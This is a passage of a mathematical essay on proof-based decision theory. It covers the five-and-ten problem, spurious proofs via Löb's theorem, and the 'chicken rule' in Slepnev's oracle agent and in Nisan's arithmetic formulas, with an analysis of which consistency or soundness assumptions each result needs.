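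Infinite first guesses lead to the ten, but for a different reason. Let ∞ be a symbol that counts as greater than every number. A first asks, for each action, whether PA proves "if A takes this action, U pays ∞". U never pays ∞, so PA proves this only if it proves that A does not take the action. If PA proved it for at least one action, A would store ∞ for that action. Since ∞ is greater than any true payoff, A would then take an action that PA proves it does not take, and PA would have a false theorem. So if PA is sound, it proves no such statement for either action, and A stores the true payoffs and takes the ten. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the chicken rule, because a proof that A will not take an action leads A to take that action or another that PA also proves A will not take.

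The examples with (5, 0) and (0, 0) did not need PA to be sound, but the one with ∞ does need an assumption of this kind, and consistency alone is too weak. Suppose A searches in PA + ¬Con(PA), a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. This theory proves that it proves everything, so it proves that A stores ∞ for both actions and takes the ten because of the tie-break. It therefore proves that A does not take the five, so A stores ∞ for the five. Because the theory is consistent, it does not prove that A does not take the ten, so A stores 10 for the ten. A compares ∞ with 10 and takes the five.

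### Which action the agent takes in general

Benson-Tilsen's main theorem extends this analysis to any finite number of actions. One action's payoff outranks another's if it is larger, and ties go to the action with the higher number. The theorem uses three relations.

- Action aₖ is *above* aᵢ if uₖ outranks uᵢ, and otherwise it is *below* aᵢ.
- Action aₖ *dominates* aᵢ if both uₖ and fₖ outrank fᵢ.
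- Action aₖ is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

By Theorem 4.5, exactly one action is safe, and A takes it. With first guesses (5, 0), for example, the ten is above the five, but the five dominates the ten because 5 is greater than 0 on both counts. So the five is safe and the ten is not. With (0, 0), the five's first guess does not outrank the ten's, and the ten is the safe action.

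Most of the proof consists in showing that A cannot take an unsafe action. An action can be unsafe in two ways.

Suppose first that aᵢ dominates aₖ. If PA proves that A does not take aₖ, A stores fₖ for aₖ. By Lemma 4.1, A stores either uᵢ or fᵢ for aᵢ, and both outrank fₖ, so A does not take aₖ. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that A does not take aₖ. Benson-Tilsen then appeals to soundness to conclude that A does not take aₖ. The appeal is convenient but not necessary, because once PA has this proof, A stores fₖ for aₖ and a higher-ranked payoff for aᵢ.

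Now suppose that A takes aₖ although aₖ fails to dominate some action aᵢ above it. If A had stored a false payoff for aₖ, PA would have proved the false statement that A does not take aₖ. PA is sound, so A must have stored the true payoff uₖ. If A had stored uᵢ for aᵢ, it would not have taken aₖ, because uᵢ outranks uₖ. So A must have stored fᵢ, and uₖ must outrank fᵢ. Since aₖ does not dominate aᵢ, its first guess fₖ cannot outrank fᵢ.

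PA can prove that A stores fᵢ for aᵢ, because a provable sentence is provably provable. So PA can also prove that if "A does not take aₖ" is provable, then A stores fₖ for aₖ and, since fᵢ outranks fₖ, does not take aₖ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that A does not take aₖ. But A does take aₖ, so PA would have to be unsound.

A always returns some action, so at least one action is safe. No two actions can both be safe. If aₖ is safe, it dominates every action above it, which makes those actions unsafe. The actions below aₖ are also unsafe, because none of them dominates aₖ.

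The analyst can find the safe action without searching for proofs. Say that aₖ *defeats* aᵢ if aₖ dominates aᵢ, or if aₖ is above aᵢ and aᵢ does not dominate it. Benson-Tilsen shows that this relation is transitive, so the analyst only has to go through the actions once, keeping the winner of each comparison. Suppose three actions pay 5, 10 and 20, with first guesses 0, 10 and 0. The second action defeats the first, because the second is above the first and the first does not dominate it. It also defeats the third, because 10 is greater than the third action's first guess of 0. A takes the second action and gets 10, although 20 was available.

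### How far "the only way to win" reaches

The paper's Corollary 4.6, "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win", concerns a designer who knows which actions and payoffs are possible but not which action leads to which payoff. According to the corollary, the only first guesses that guarantee the best available payoff are ∞ for every action, or the least upper bound of the possible payoffs for every action.

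To prove this, let aᵢ be the action whose first guess, fᵢ, ranks lowest, and suppose that fᵢ is less than some possible payoff y. If another action aₖ pays y, it dominates aᵢ, and A never takes aᵢ, however much aᵢ pays. For example, suppose both first guesses are 100, the first action pays 1,000, and the second pays 200. A then takes the second action and gets 200.

The argument works only if aᵢ can yield more than y, which is impossible if y is the highest possible payoff. So the uniqueness claim fails for some finite sets of payoffs. Suppose there are two actions and the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10. The first guesses (10, 5) always lead to the best available payoff, although they are neither infinite nor both equal to 10. The first action can dominate the second only if it yields 10, the highest payoff. The second can never dominate the first, because its first guess is lower. If neither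 dominates the other, the action above is safe. The corollary holds as stated when there is no highest payoff.

"Win" here means winning whatever the actions' payoffs are. In the five-and-ten problem, seven of the nine pairs in the table lead the agent to take the ten, so a designer who knew the payoffs would not need infinite first guesses.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), a survey of decision problems on which advanced AI systems might fail, cites Benson-Tilsen as showing that, to avoid spurious proofs, an agent must be willing to defy a proof that it will take a given action. This is broader than the corollary, which compares different first guesses for one design, in which an agent with an oracle stores a single payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest one. The corollary does not cover the agents that Fallenstein described,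 which act only on a proof that an action achieves a fixed goal. Benson-Tilsen's paper claims only "some small evidence" that agents may have to limit their self-knowledge in this way if they know all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

Another design gets a similar effect from the order in which it searches for proofs. The agent in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it goes through the actions and takes the first one that PA proves leads to that payoff. If it finds no proof, it takes a default action. It has no separate rule for actions that PA proves it will not take.

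In the five-and-ten problem, this agent might first ask whether PA proves that taking the five gives utility 10. Since U returns 5 for taking the five, such a proof would imply that the agent does not take it. But the agent would take the five if the answer were yes, and PA could prove that too, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the answer is no. The agent next asks whether PA proves that taking the ten gives utility 10. The answer is yes, because this follows from the source code of U, so the agent takes the ten.

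Soares and Fallenstein argue from the consistency of PA that the agent gets the best provably attainable outcome in general. With a third action, consistency is not enough. Suppose the actions pay 5, 7 and 10, and the agent considers them in that order and searches for proofs in PA + ¬Con(PA). This theory proves that the answer to the agent's first question is yes, and therefore that the agent takes the first action. The actual answer is no, because the theory is consistent. But since the theory proves that the agent takes the first action, it also proves that the agent does not take the second, and hence that the second action pays 10. The agent therefore takes the second action and gets 7. This cannot happen if the agent's theory is sound, because the agent then gets the payoff it has proved for its action. Their conclusion therefore holds for PA, given that PA is sound.

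The protection also depends on the agent's action coming from the search. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High" yields 3, "Medium" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. PA proves that the program does not return "Medium", so it also proves that if the program returns "Medium", the world yields 3. If the search checks "Medium" before "High", it selects "Medium" as the best action.

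## The chicken rule and the argument that it works

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Slepnev posted in December 2011, describes an agent with a provability oracle for S. The agent works in three steps, starting with a rule about actions that S proves the agent will not take.

```
A:  1. for each action a:
           if S proves A ≠ a, return a
    2. for each action a:
           find a payoff u such that S proves (A = a → U = u)
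           if some action has no such payoff, give up
    3. return the action with the highest payoff from step 2
```

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe". If S proves that A will not take some action, A takes such an action and makes the theorem false. So if all of S's theorems are true, S proves no such theorem, and A gets through step 1 without acting.

The rule comes from Vladimir Nesov. He recalled in the comments that he had worked it out that April, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He and others on a decision theory mailing list were then discussing agents without oracles. A few days before the post, Slepnev suggested a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much nicer result there.

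Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls the rule a diagonal step and compares it to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a universal predictor existed, a program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted. The prediction would be wrong, so no universal predictor exists. The agent treats S similarly, by taking any action that S proves it won't take. But S does exist, so the conclusion is instead that S, if sound, does not rule out any of the agent's actions.

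### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds 1,000, and a second box holds either 1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the second box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). A predictor has put the million in the second box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. In Slepnev's version, the predictor makes its prediction by running A.

```
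U:  box1 = 1,000
    box2 = 1,000,000 if A = 1, otherwise 0
    if A = 1, return box2
    otherwise return box1 + box2
```

U refers to A twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Both times it is the same program with the same output, so taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000.

Nesov describes how an agent with only steps 2 and 3 could go wrong here. It might find proofs of "A = 1 → U = 0" and "A = 2 → U = 1,000" before any others. It would then compare 0 with 1,000 and take both boxes, which would make the first implication true. Slepnev proves two lemmas to show that step 1 prevents this.

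**Lemma 1.** S proves "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 → U = 1,000".

Both follow from the source code of U. If A = 1, the second box holds 1,000,000 and U returns that amount. If A = 2, the second box is empty and U returns 1,000. The proof uses nothing about how A works.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose S also proves "A = 1 → U = 42". Since U returns only one value, S can combine this theorem with Lemma 1 to prove A ≠ 1. In step 1, the oracle then reports at least one action that S proves A will not take, and A returns the first such action it checks. This is action 1, unless S also proves A ≠ 2 and A checks action 2 first. In either case, A returns an action b for which S proves A ≠ b.

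So far, the argument needs S only to carry out elementary reasoning about source code. It shows that if S proved a second payoff for action 1, S would have a false theorem. To conclude that S proves no second payoff, we have to assume that S has no false theorems of this kind, which Slepnev does by assuming that S is sound. The same argument works for action 2 and for any wrong payoff in place of 42.

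Slepnev first wrote that a second payoff would make S inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" when a reader objected. If A returns 1 and S proves A ≠ 1, S has proved something false, so it is unsound. It is inconsistent only if it also proves A = 1, which takes a further argument to show.

If S is sound, step 1 finds nothing, step 2 finds the payoffs in Lemma 1 and no others, and step 3 returns action 1. U then pays 1,000,000.

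One assumption is enough for steps 1 and 2, because S proves a wrong payoff for an action exactly when it proves that A does not take that action.

A reader asked what the point was, since a program that always returns 1 also gets the million. Slepnev answered that A works for many different world programs. If S proves that some action is optimal, A takes it. An earlier agent of his had needed a limit on proof length, which he disliked because nothing in the world program determines what the limit should be.

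The two lemmas also apply to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of A. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Both players run the same program, so S proves from the source code of U that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. For the same reason as before, S proves no other payoffs, so A cooperates.

### The five and the ten

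In the five-and-ten problem, S proves "A = 5 → U = 5" and "A = 10 → U = 10" from the source code of U. If S also proved "A = 10 → U = 0", it would prove A ≠ 10, and step 1 would make A return an action that S proves A does not take. A sound S therefore cannot prove "A = 10 → U = 0". So A finds that taking the five gives utility 5 and taking the ten gives utility 10, and it takes the ten.

The chicken rule also blocks the argument that made Demski and Garrabrant's agent take the five. That argument began with □P → A = 5, where P is the spurious sentence that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0. For Slepnev's agent, a proof of P leads to a proof of A ≠ 10. If the agent checks the ten first, the rule then makes it take the ten, so the first line becomes □P → A = 10. Since P implies A ≠ 10, S now proves □P → ¬P instead of the □P → P that Löb's theorem requires.

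Under the rule, absurd conditionals such as "A = 5 → U = 1,000,000" are still true because A takes the ten, but S can't prove them. According to Slepnev, the oracle keeps determinism just beyond what the formal system can prove.

### Taking the refuted action instead of skipping it

Step 1 looks perverse. A more natural response to a proof that A will not take an action would be to drop that action. One reader of Slepnev's post suggested removing the chicken rule, finding payoffs as before, and choosing the best action among those that S does not rule out. A reply called this fatalist decision-making, because an agent whose theory proves that it takes a certain action would take it regardless of its consequences.

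Löb's theorem shows how badly the suggestion fails. The modified agent never returns an action if S proves that it doesn't return it. S can read this off the source code, so for every action a it proves

□(A ≠ a) → A ≠ a.

By Löb's theorem, S proves A ≠ a for every action a. The agent therefore rules out all its actions and returns none of them, regardless of the utility they would have produced. If we gave it a default action for this situation, it would still rule out all the others and take the default.

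Other readers tried to distinguish silly conditionals from serious ones directly. Under one proposal, "A = a → U = u" is silly if its shortest proof first proves A ≠ a. A reply pointed out that someone could maliciously adjust the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any argument that the agent behaves well would then depend on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs.

Another proposal was to trust only conditionals that S can prove without looking at A, as in Lemma 1. This is also harder than it sounds, because the occurrences of A in U are not marked. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the agent may have to work out that the other player runs an equivalent program. An agent that substituted a fixed action only for itself would work out how the other player responds to a program that always cooperates or always defects, and would conclude that it should defect.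 Slepnev's agent can use any equivalence that S proves, so it still wins if someone scrambles the source code of U, as long as S can prove the scrambled program equivalent to the original.

### Self-knowledge and self-modification

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge. The rule does limit what the agent can prove about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an analyst who assumes that S is sound can prove that A takes the ten, but S cannot prove it, since such a proof would trigger step 1.

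The agent loses less than this may suggest, because to choose between actions it only needs to predict what follows if it takes each one. Nesov distinguishes such predictions from predicting an action outright. The rule prevents S from proving "A cooperates", but S can still prove "if A cooperates, the other player cooperates". Benson-Tilsen's corollary about first guesses also suggests that, at least for the agents it covers, a designer who does not know the payoffs has few alternatives to the rule.

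Benson-Tilsen also asks whether an agent that could rewrite its source code would delete the rule, and leaves the question open. An analyst who takes S to be sound will conclude that the rule never fires but is still worth keeping, because without it S might prove spurious payoffs. The agent cannot prove in S that the rule never fires, so it has no proof that the rule is harmless. Such a proof would have to show that S does not prove A ≠ a for any action a, and a consistent S proves no sentence of the form ¬□P. If the payoff from keeping or deleting the rule depends on what the agent will do afterwards, S may not prove a payoff for either choice.

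A more practical complaint is that no computer can run a program with this oracle. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a closely related agent that also needs an oracle, and calls this forgivable because the agent is meant to define what choosing the best policy means and is not a practical algorithm. Nesov also describes a version of the rule that needs no oracle and applies only to proofs found within a fixed number of steps.

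### Actions without a provable payoff

If S proves no payoff for some action, A gives up in step 2. In Slepnev's words, it should "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". He concedes that it is easy to write a world program that makes A give up, and claims success only for Newcomb's problem and some similar cases.

Slepnev calls a problem fair if, roughly, the payoff depends only on the agent's action. A problem that rewards an agent for having a particular source code is unfair. For any decision theory, someone can construct such a problem to punish it, so he does not consider these problems good tests. He hopes that the problems in which A does not give up roughly match the fair ones, but says he has no strong argument for this.

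Some unfair problems are less contrived. A reader mentioned payoffs that shrink as the agent uses more time, energy or memory to decide, as they would for anyone working on an urgent medical problem. Slepnev knew of a tentative theory by Wei Dai that covers some of these cases, but did not find it very convincing.

Another reader proposed a way for the agent to avoid giving up. If at least one action has a provable positive payoff, the agent could count every action without a provable payoff as worth 0 and choose as usual. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program, but he was reluctant to call the resulting choice optimal, because an action counted as 0 might have a higher payoff than the one the agent takes. Actions without provable payoffs often arise in games between players in different positions, and he did not want to suggest that he had a good solution for those games.

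### Two agents that check their actions in different orders

Slepnev's algorithm does not specify the order in which step 1 goes through the actions. For one agent in the five-and-ten problem, either order works if S is sound. But in a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that are otherwise alike, a difference in order can prevent cooperation, a problem that came to light in 2013.

In this example, the payoffs are the same as before and S is PA. Agent A first checks whether PA proves that A does not defect. Its opponent, B, first checks whether PA proves that B does not cooperate. Each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself.

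PA + ¬Con(PA) is a consistent but unsound theory that proves PA inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that when the two agents meet, both stop at their first check. It also proves that A defects and gets 5, while B cooperates and gets 0.

This limits what PA can prove. If PA proved "if A defects, A gets 1", then PA + ¬Con(PA) would prove it too, and would prove that A gets both 1 and 5. Since PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, the only payoff PA can prove for A's defecting is 5. Likewise, the only payoff PA can prove for B's cooperating is 0.

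Assume that PA is sound, so that step 1 does not fire for either agent. B never cooperates, because it would have to compare a payoff of 0 for cooperating with a payoff of 1 or 5 for defecting. If A got through step 2, it would have found a payoff of 5 for defecting, the highest possible payoff, and would defect. By soundness, it would get 5, which requires B to cooperate. B never cooperates, so A must give up in step 2.

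The criticism is correct, but it does not refute Slepnev's result. His claim about the prisoner's dilemma covers only identical agents, and he told a reader in 2011 that he had no good solution for other cases. The criticism adds that even a difference most programmers would consider trivial puts two agents outside his claim. Changing step 1 so that the agent goes through all the theorems of PA, and acts on the first one that rules out any action, doesn't help in general, because two agents might list the theorems in different orders and stop at different actions.

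The same limit on provable payoffs applies in the five-and-ten problem, but it does no harm there. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the agent takes whichever bill it checks first and that this bill pays its usual amount, so the only payoff PA can prove for that bill is the right one. If U's payoffs depended on what PA proves, the only provable payoff could be wrong.

### Contradictions that do not start from the action

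Another criticism is that the rule covers proofs about the agent's action but misses proofs about things that accompany it. Suppose the agent always pictures the number on a bill just before taking it, and at no other time. Brain scans show that it will picture a 5 and will not picture a 10. If it took the ten, it would have pictured a 10. So assuming it takes the ten leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff for the ten follows. This derivation doesn't require first proving which bill the agent takes. A perfect predictor's forecast could replace the mental picture in this argument.

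This does not work against Slepnev's agent. If S proves that A will not picture a 10, and also that A pictures a 10 if it takes the ten, then S proves A ≠ 10. In general, if S derives a contradiction from "A = 10", it can prove A ≠ 10 in one more step. The oracle detects any proof of A ≠ 10, so step 1 would fire. A sound S therefore cannot prove both facts about the picture.

The scenario is a problem for an agent that checks for such proofs in one theory and evaluates its actions in a stronger one. If the agent used the scan results only in step 2, step 1 might find no such proof and step 2 could still produce a spurious payoff. If it used them as axioms in both steps, the proof of A ≠ 10 would trigger the chicken rule. If the theory ruled out only the ten, the agent would then take the ten and picture a 10, and the scan would have been wrong. This agent therefore cannot have a reliable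 scan of this kind as an axiom.

A broader, related criticism is that the rule is a hack because it prevents one kind of contradiction without explaining how an agent should construct counterfactuals. This seems right, since Slepnev's post describes the lack of an exact distinction between silly and serious counterfactuals as the bigger problem with earlier approaches, and the rule does not supply that distinction. The post defines optimal action relative to S.

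One commenter on the post at first thought the rule looked like a general method for constructing counterfactual worlds. If S is sound, the rule ensures that S remains consistent when we add "A = a" as an axiom, for any action a. Each extended theory then describes a possible course of events, even when a is not the action A actually takes. The commenter soon found this less interesting, because we could get something similar more easily by replacing A, wherever it occurs in the world, with an equivalent program whose behaviour S cannot determine. But this requires finding every occurrence of A, which the commenter considered the problem that needed solving.

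## What the analyst must assume, and why the agent cannot prove it

The argument for the chicken rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* assumes that S is sound. If S proves A ≠ 1, the rule makes A return 1, so S has proved a false statement. Consistency would be enough to rule this out if S then also had to prove A = 1.

Whether S proves A = 1 depends on the order of the checks in step 1. Suppose A checks action 2 before action 1. A proof in S of A = 1 then has to establish that the check of action 1 succeeds, which means that S proves A ≠ 1. D1 guarantees that S can prove this, although Misha, the reader who objected to Slepnev's original word "inconsistent", doubted it. The proof also has to establish that the check of action 2 failed, because otherwise A would have returned 2. That is a sentence of the form ¬□P, and a consistent S proves no such sentence. So S can have the false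 theorem A ≠ 1 and still be consistent, which is why "unsound" is the right word in this case.

If A checks action 1 first, there is no earlier check, and "inconsistent" was right. So how much the analyst must assume depends on where an action comes in the order of checks.

### One more box for each action

Let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be the actions in the order A checks them. S proves each of the following lines.

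1. □(A ≠ a₁) → A = a₁. *From the source code of A.*
2. □(A ≠ a₁) → □□(A ≠ a₁). *D3.*
3. □□(A ≠ a₁) → □(A = a₁). *Line 1, with D1 and D2.*
4. □(A ≠ a₁) → □⊥. *By lines 2 and 3, S proves both A = a₁ and A ≠ a₁.*

If S proves that A does not take the action A checks first, S is inconsistent. The source code gives a weaker premise for the next action, because A reaches the second check only if the first one fails.

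5. □(A ≠ a₂) → (A = a₂ or □(A ≠ a₁)). *From the source code of A.*
6. □(A ≠ a₂) → (A = a₂ or □⊥). *From lines 4 and 5.*
7. □(A ≠ a₂) → □(A = a₂ or □⊥). *From line 6, by the same steps as in lines 2 and 3.*
8. □(A ≠ a₂) → □□⊥. *S also proves A ≠ a₂, which leaves only □⊥.*

A commenter on Slepnev's post derived the result for a₁ and claimed that the proof generalises to the later actions, so that any use of the chicken rule would show that S is inconsistent. Another commenter tried this for two actions and derived only line 8. The first commenter's claim is wrong, as the next example shows.

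The pattern continues with one more box for each action. Here □ᵏ⊥ means ⊥ with k boxes in front of it. If S rules out aₖ, then either A returns aₖ or S has ruled out an earlier action, and the second case implies □ᵏ⁻¹⊥. The steps from line 6 to line 8 then give □ᵏ⊥.

The converse also holds. If S is inconsistent, it rules out every action, so A returns a₁. S can prove this, so it proves □⊥ → A ≠ a₂. If □□⊥ is true, S proves □⊥ and therefore A ≠ a₂. Repeating the argument for each later action gives

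S ⊢ □(A ≠ aₖ) ↔ □ᵏ⊥.

With n actions, the chicken rule never fires if and only if ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true, so this is exactly what the analyst must assume. For an agent that searches for proofs in PA, each additional action requires the analyst to assume the consistency of the next theory in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on.

Soundness makes all of these statements true, so it is enough for any number of actions. The analyst can assume less, namely that S is consistent and proves □P only when it also proves P. If □□□⊥ were true, S would prove □□⊥, then □⊥, and then ⊥, which contradicts its consistency. An exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives the second condition for PA from PA's soundness. PA + ¬Con(PA) fails that condition, since it proves □⊥ without proving ⊥.

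### A consistent theory whose agent takes the five

Let S be PA + ¬Con(PA), and let A check the ten first and the five second. S proves the following lines.

1. □⊥. *By the added axiom, PA proves a contradiction, and every PA proof is also a proof in S.*
2. □(A ≠ 10). *A contradiction implies everything.*
3. A = 10. *A checks the ten first, and line 2 makes that check succeed.*
4. A ≠ 5. *A returns only one value.*

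The analyst can now work out from outside what A does.

5. S does not prove A ≠ 10. *S proves A = 10, and it is consistent.*
6. A returns 5. *The oracle answers no for the ten and yes for the five.*

S proves that the agent takes the ten, and because of that theorem the agent takes the five. The agent never gets to step 2, so the payoffs have no influence, and it would take the five even if the ten were worth a million dollars.

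The analyst can prove all this in PA + Con(PA), because PA proves that if PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬Con(PA). So PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that this program returns 10, PA + Con(PA) proves that it returns 5, and it does return 5.

The discussion under Slepnev's post contains the general result that if S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, A takes the action it checks second. The commenter who wrote out the proof assumed that A has only two actions and did not know how to handle more. The assumption is unnecessary, because line 4 of the earlier derivation shows that a consistent S does not rule out a₁.

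This leaves three cases for the five-and-ten problem: S is inconsistent, S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, or S does not prove its own inconsistency.

| | A checks the five first | A checks the ten first |
|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | takes the five | takes the ten |
| ¬□⊥, but □□⊥ | takes the ten | takes the five |
| ¬□□⊥ | takes the ten | takes the ten |

A compares payoffs only in the last row. In the other two rows it acts on the chicken rule, and whether it gets the ten depends on the order of the checks. The left-hand column also shows that if A checks the five first, an analyst who assumes only that S is consistent can prove that A takes the ten. That analyst still can't tell whether A took the ten because of its payoff.

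Although nobody would choose PA + ¬Con(PA) on purpose, it is consistent, so no argument that assumes only consistency can show that the rule works for every order of checks. Other theories fail at a later check. Let S be PA with the added axiom that PA+1 is inconsistent. If PA is sound, S does not prove its own inconsistency, so an agent using S takes the better of two bills. But S does prove □□⊥, so □□□⊥ is true, and with three bills the agent takes whichever it checks third.

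A different way of searching avoids the extra boxes. Suppose the agent goes through the proofs of S in order and takes the first action that any of them rules out. If there is such a proof, the search stops at the first one, which has some code number m and rules out some action a. S proves by calculation that m codes this proof and that no smaller number codes a proof ruling out any action. So S proves that the agent returns a, and since S also proves that it does not, S is inconsistent. For this version, consistency is enough for any number of actions. Even with PA + ¬Con(PA) as its theory, the agent gets through step 1, finds the right payoffs from the source code of U and takes the ten. This method is related to Rosser's variant of □, which also depends on which proof comes first.

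So consistency is not enough here because Slepnev chose to check the actions separately. Soundness can still matter in other problems, where an unsound S might prove a false payoff without ruling out any action.

### The same agent as a formula

In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) writes out the proofs for a version of Slepnev's agent that is a formula of PA instead of a program and needs no oracle. The formula has to mention the provability of sentences about itself, which the diagonal lemma makes possible. No computer can evaluate it in general, but PA can define which action it picks out.

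The agent chooses between C and D, as in "cooperate" and "defect", by going down a list:

- If PA proves that the agent does not choose D, it chooses D.
- If PA proves that the agent does not choose C, it chooses C.
- If PA proves a payoff for each action, and the payoff for C is higher, it chooses C.
- Otherwise, it chooses D.

The agent therefore checks D first, and Nisan's Lemma 1 gives the same three cases as the table. If PA is inconsistent, the agent chooses D. If PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not, it chooses C. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, PA rules out neither action and the agent never plays chicken.

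Proposition 2 in the same post covers any world that pays a fixed amount for each action, including the five-and-ten problem. It assumes that PA + Con(PA) is consistent (¬□□⊥) and concludes that the agent chooses C if and only if C pays more. If C does pay more, PA can prove both payoffs from the definition of the world, so the third rule applies. If it doesn't, the third rule could apply only if PA proved a wrong payoff for one of the actions. PA would then also prove that the agent doesn't take that action, which Lemma 1 excludes.

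If C pays more, it is enough to assume that PA is consistent, because the agent then chooses C whether or not PA + Con(PA) is consistent. If C pays less, the analyst must also assume that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and this is enough. Without it, PA could be consistent and the agent would still choose C, the worse option.

The three cases are more useful in Nisan's prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Both players use the same formula, but each has a different index, which specifies whose payoff to compare. The proof in PA that they choose alike therefore has to go through what each player does in every case, which would be unnecessary for two copies of one program.

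If PA is inconsistent, both players defect. If PA is consistent and PA + Con(PA) is not, both cooperate. In the remaining case, neither plays chicken. If one player cooperates in this case, PA must have proved that cooperating gives that player a higher payoff. Cooperating can yield only 1 or −1 and defecting only 0 or 2, so the proved payoffs must be 1 and 0. These are the payoffs for matching actions, so PA proves that the players' actions match. By symmetry, PA proves the same payoffs for the other player, who therefore cooperates too.

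The players make the same choice in all three cases, so PA proves that they do, without assuming anything about its own consistency. PA therefore also proves that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0. The analyst needs ¬□□⊥ only at the end, to conclude that neither player triggers the chicken rule and both cooperate.

PA cannot prove that two agents choose alike if they check their actions in different orders, because they would do different things if PA were inconsistent.

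The formula treats C and D differently, so Nisan also checked the game with the two labels exchanged, where both players do well by choosing D. Under the same assumption, the players again reach the outcome that is better for both.

### Why S cannot supply the guarantee

Every step of these derivations is available in S itself. In the five-and-ten problem, S proves

¬□□⊥ → A = 10.

So S has the source code and all of the reasoning, and lacks only the premise. It cannot prove ¬□□⊥, because that implies ¬□⊥. It also cannot prove that the rule never fires, even for the version that acts on the first suitable proof, where the analyst needs to assume less.

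A proof in S of A = 10 would not help either, because it would trigger the rule. If A checks the five first, S is inconsistent. If A checks the ten first and S is consistent, A moves on from the ten and takes the five. Either way, S is not sound. Slepnev confirmed, in reply to a reader, that S cannot prove Lemma 2, the claim that S proves no wrong payoffs.

Con(S) is unprovable because of Gödel's theorem, which would apply even if A had no chicken rule, whereas A = 10 is unprovable because of the rule. Some theories much weaker than PA do prove their own consistency, because they lack the arithmetic that Gödel's argument needs. The theories Dan Willard studied, for example, cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. An agent that used such a theory with the chicken rule would still take an action the theory proved it would not take, so a sound theory of this kind could not prove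 which action the agent takes. By contrast, PA proves that Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which has no such rule, takes the five.

Proving consistency separately for each derivation, which is weaker than proving the sentence Con(S), would not help the agent. Artemov (2019), in *The Provability of Consistency*, questions whether Con(S) fairly represents the consistency of a theory. David Hilbert, who wanted to prove mathematics free of contradiction, took consistency to mean that any given sequence of formulas is not a derivation of a contradiction. PA, if consistent, can prove this for each sequence separately. This may matter for what consistency means, but PA + ¬Con(PA) proves each of these separate claims too, and its agent takes the five when it checks the ten first. The agent's choice depends on whether any proof rules out a given action, so S would have to exclude all the possible proofs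 at once.

Even if S proved the guarantee, the proof would give someone who doubts S no reason to trust it. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one stating its own consistency. If S were inconsistent, it would prove that the rule never fires and that A takes the ten, even though A would take whichever bill it checked first.

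S can, however, verify that the analyst has a proof. "PA+2 proves A = 10" is a claim that a certain finite list of sentences exists, and PA can check the list. A comment under the forum post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* describes stronger systems as having more confidence rather than more knowledge. PA proves that PA + Con(PA) proves Con(PA), but it does not prove Con(PA). An agent that searches in PA could likewise confirm that every line of the analyst's argument follows from the analyst's axioms. It would still have no proof that it takes the ten, and the chicken rule would not fire, because only a proof in S triggers it.

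### Which system proves that A returns 1?

In Slepnev's Newcomb example, action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both. The reader who concluded that any system able to carry out Slepnev's proof must be unsound started with a reasonable question about this example. If A returns 1 and S cannot prove it, which system does prove it, and why should we believe that system is sound?

One answer was that any system people ordinarily use to reason about the soundness of PA would presumably be enough. Another was that assuming PA is sound does little further harm, since the algorithm already requires a halting oracle.

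The reader objected that if a system proves A = 1, it also proves A ≠ 2, which would make A return 2 in step 1.

When another commenter asked for a justification, the reader wrote that this happens when the system in question "is used as the system S", but the analyst's theory is not S.

The reader then asked why the system used to evaluate A does not meet the requirements for S, since the post requires only that S prove the two payoffs. This is a better objection, because ZFC does meet them. But replacing PA with ZFC in step 1 produces a different program, and the reader had applied a theorem about the original program to the new one. ZFC proves that the PA agent returns 1, but if ZFC is sound, it does not prove the same about the ZFC agent.

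The reader eventually accepted that S, if sound, cannot prove A = 1, but proposed replacing both systems with common sense. Using common sense, we can easily conclude that A returns 1 and hence does not return 2, without also inferring, as we could in PA, that returning 2 would have paid some enormous sum. A commenter replied that nobody had said how to turn common sense into a system of inference that A could search. The commenter also pointed out that keeping the outside reasoning separate from S explains the wrong conclusion without changing any ordinary rule of logic.

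The proposal also has a more specific fault. Step 1 looks for a proof of A ≠ 2, not for absurd conditionals, and the reader had just granted that common sense proves A ≠ 2. An agent that searched in common sense would therefore act on the chicken rule and take both boxes, unless it first checked for a refutation of action 1 and found one. Giving up the material conditional does not help as long as the agent's own theory predicts its action.

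### A stronger theory for each agent

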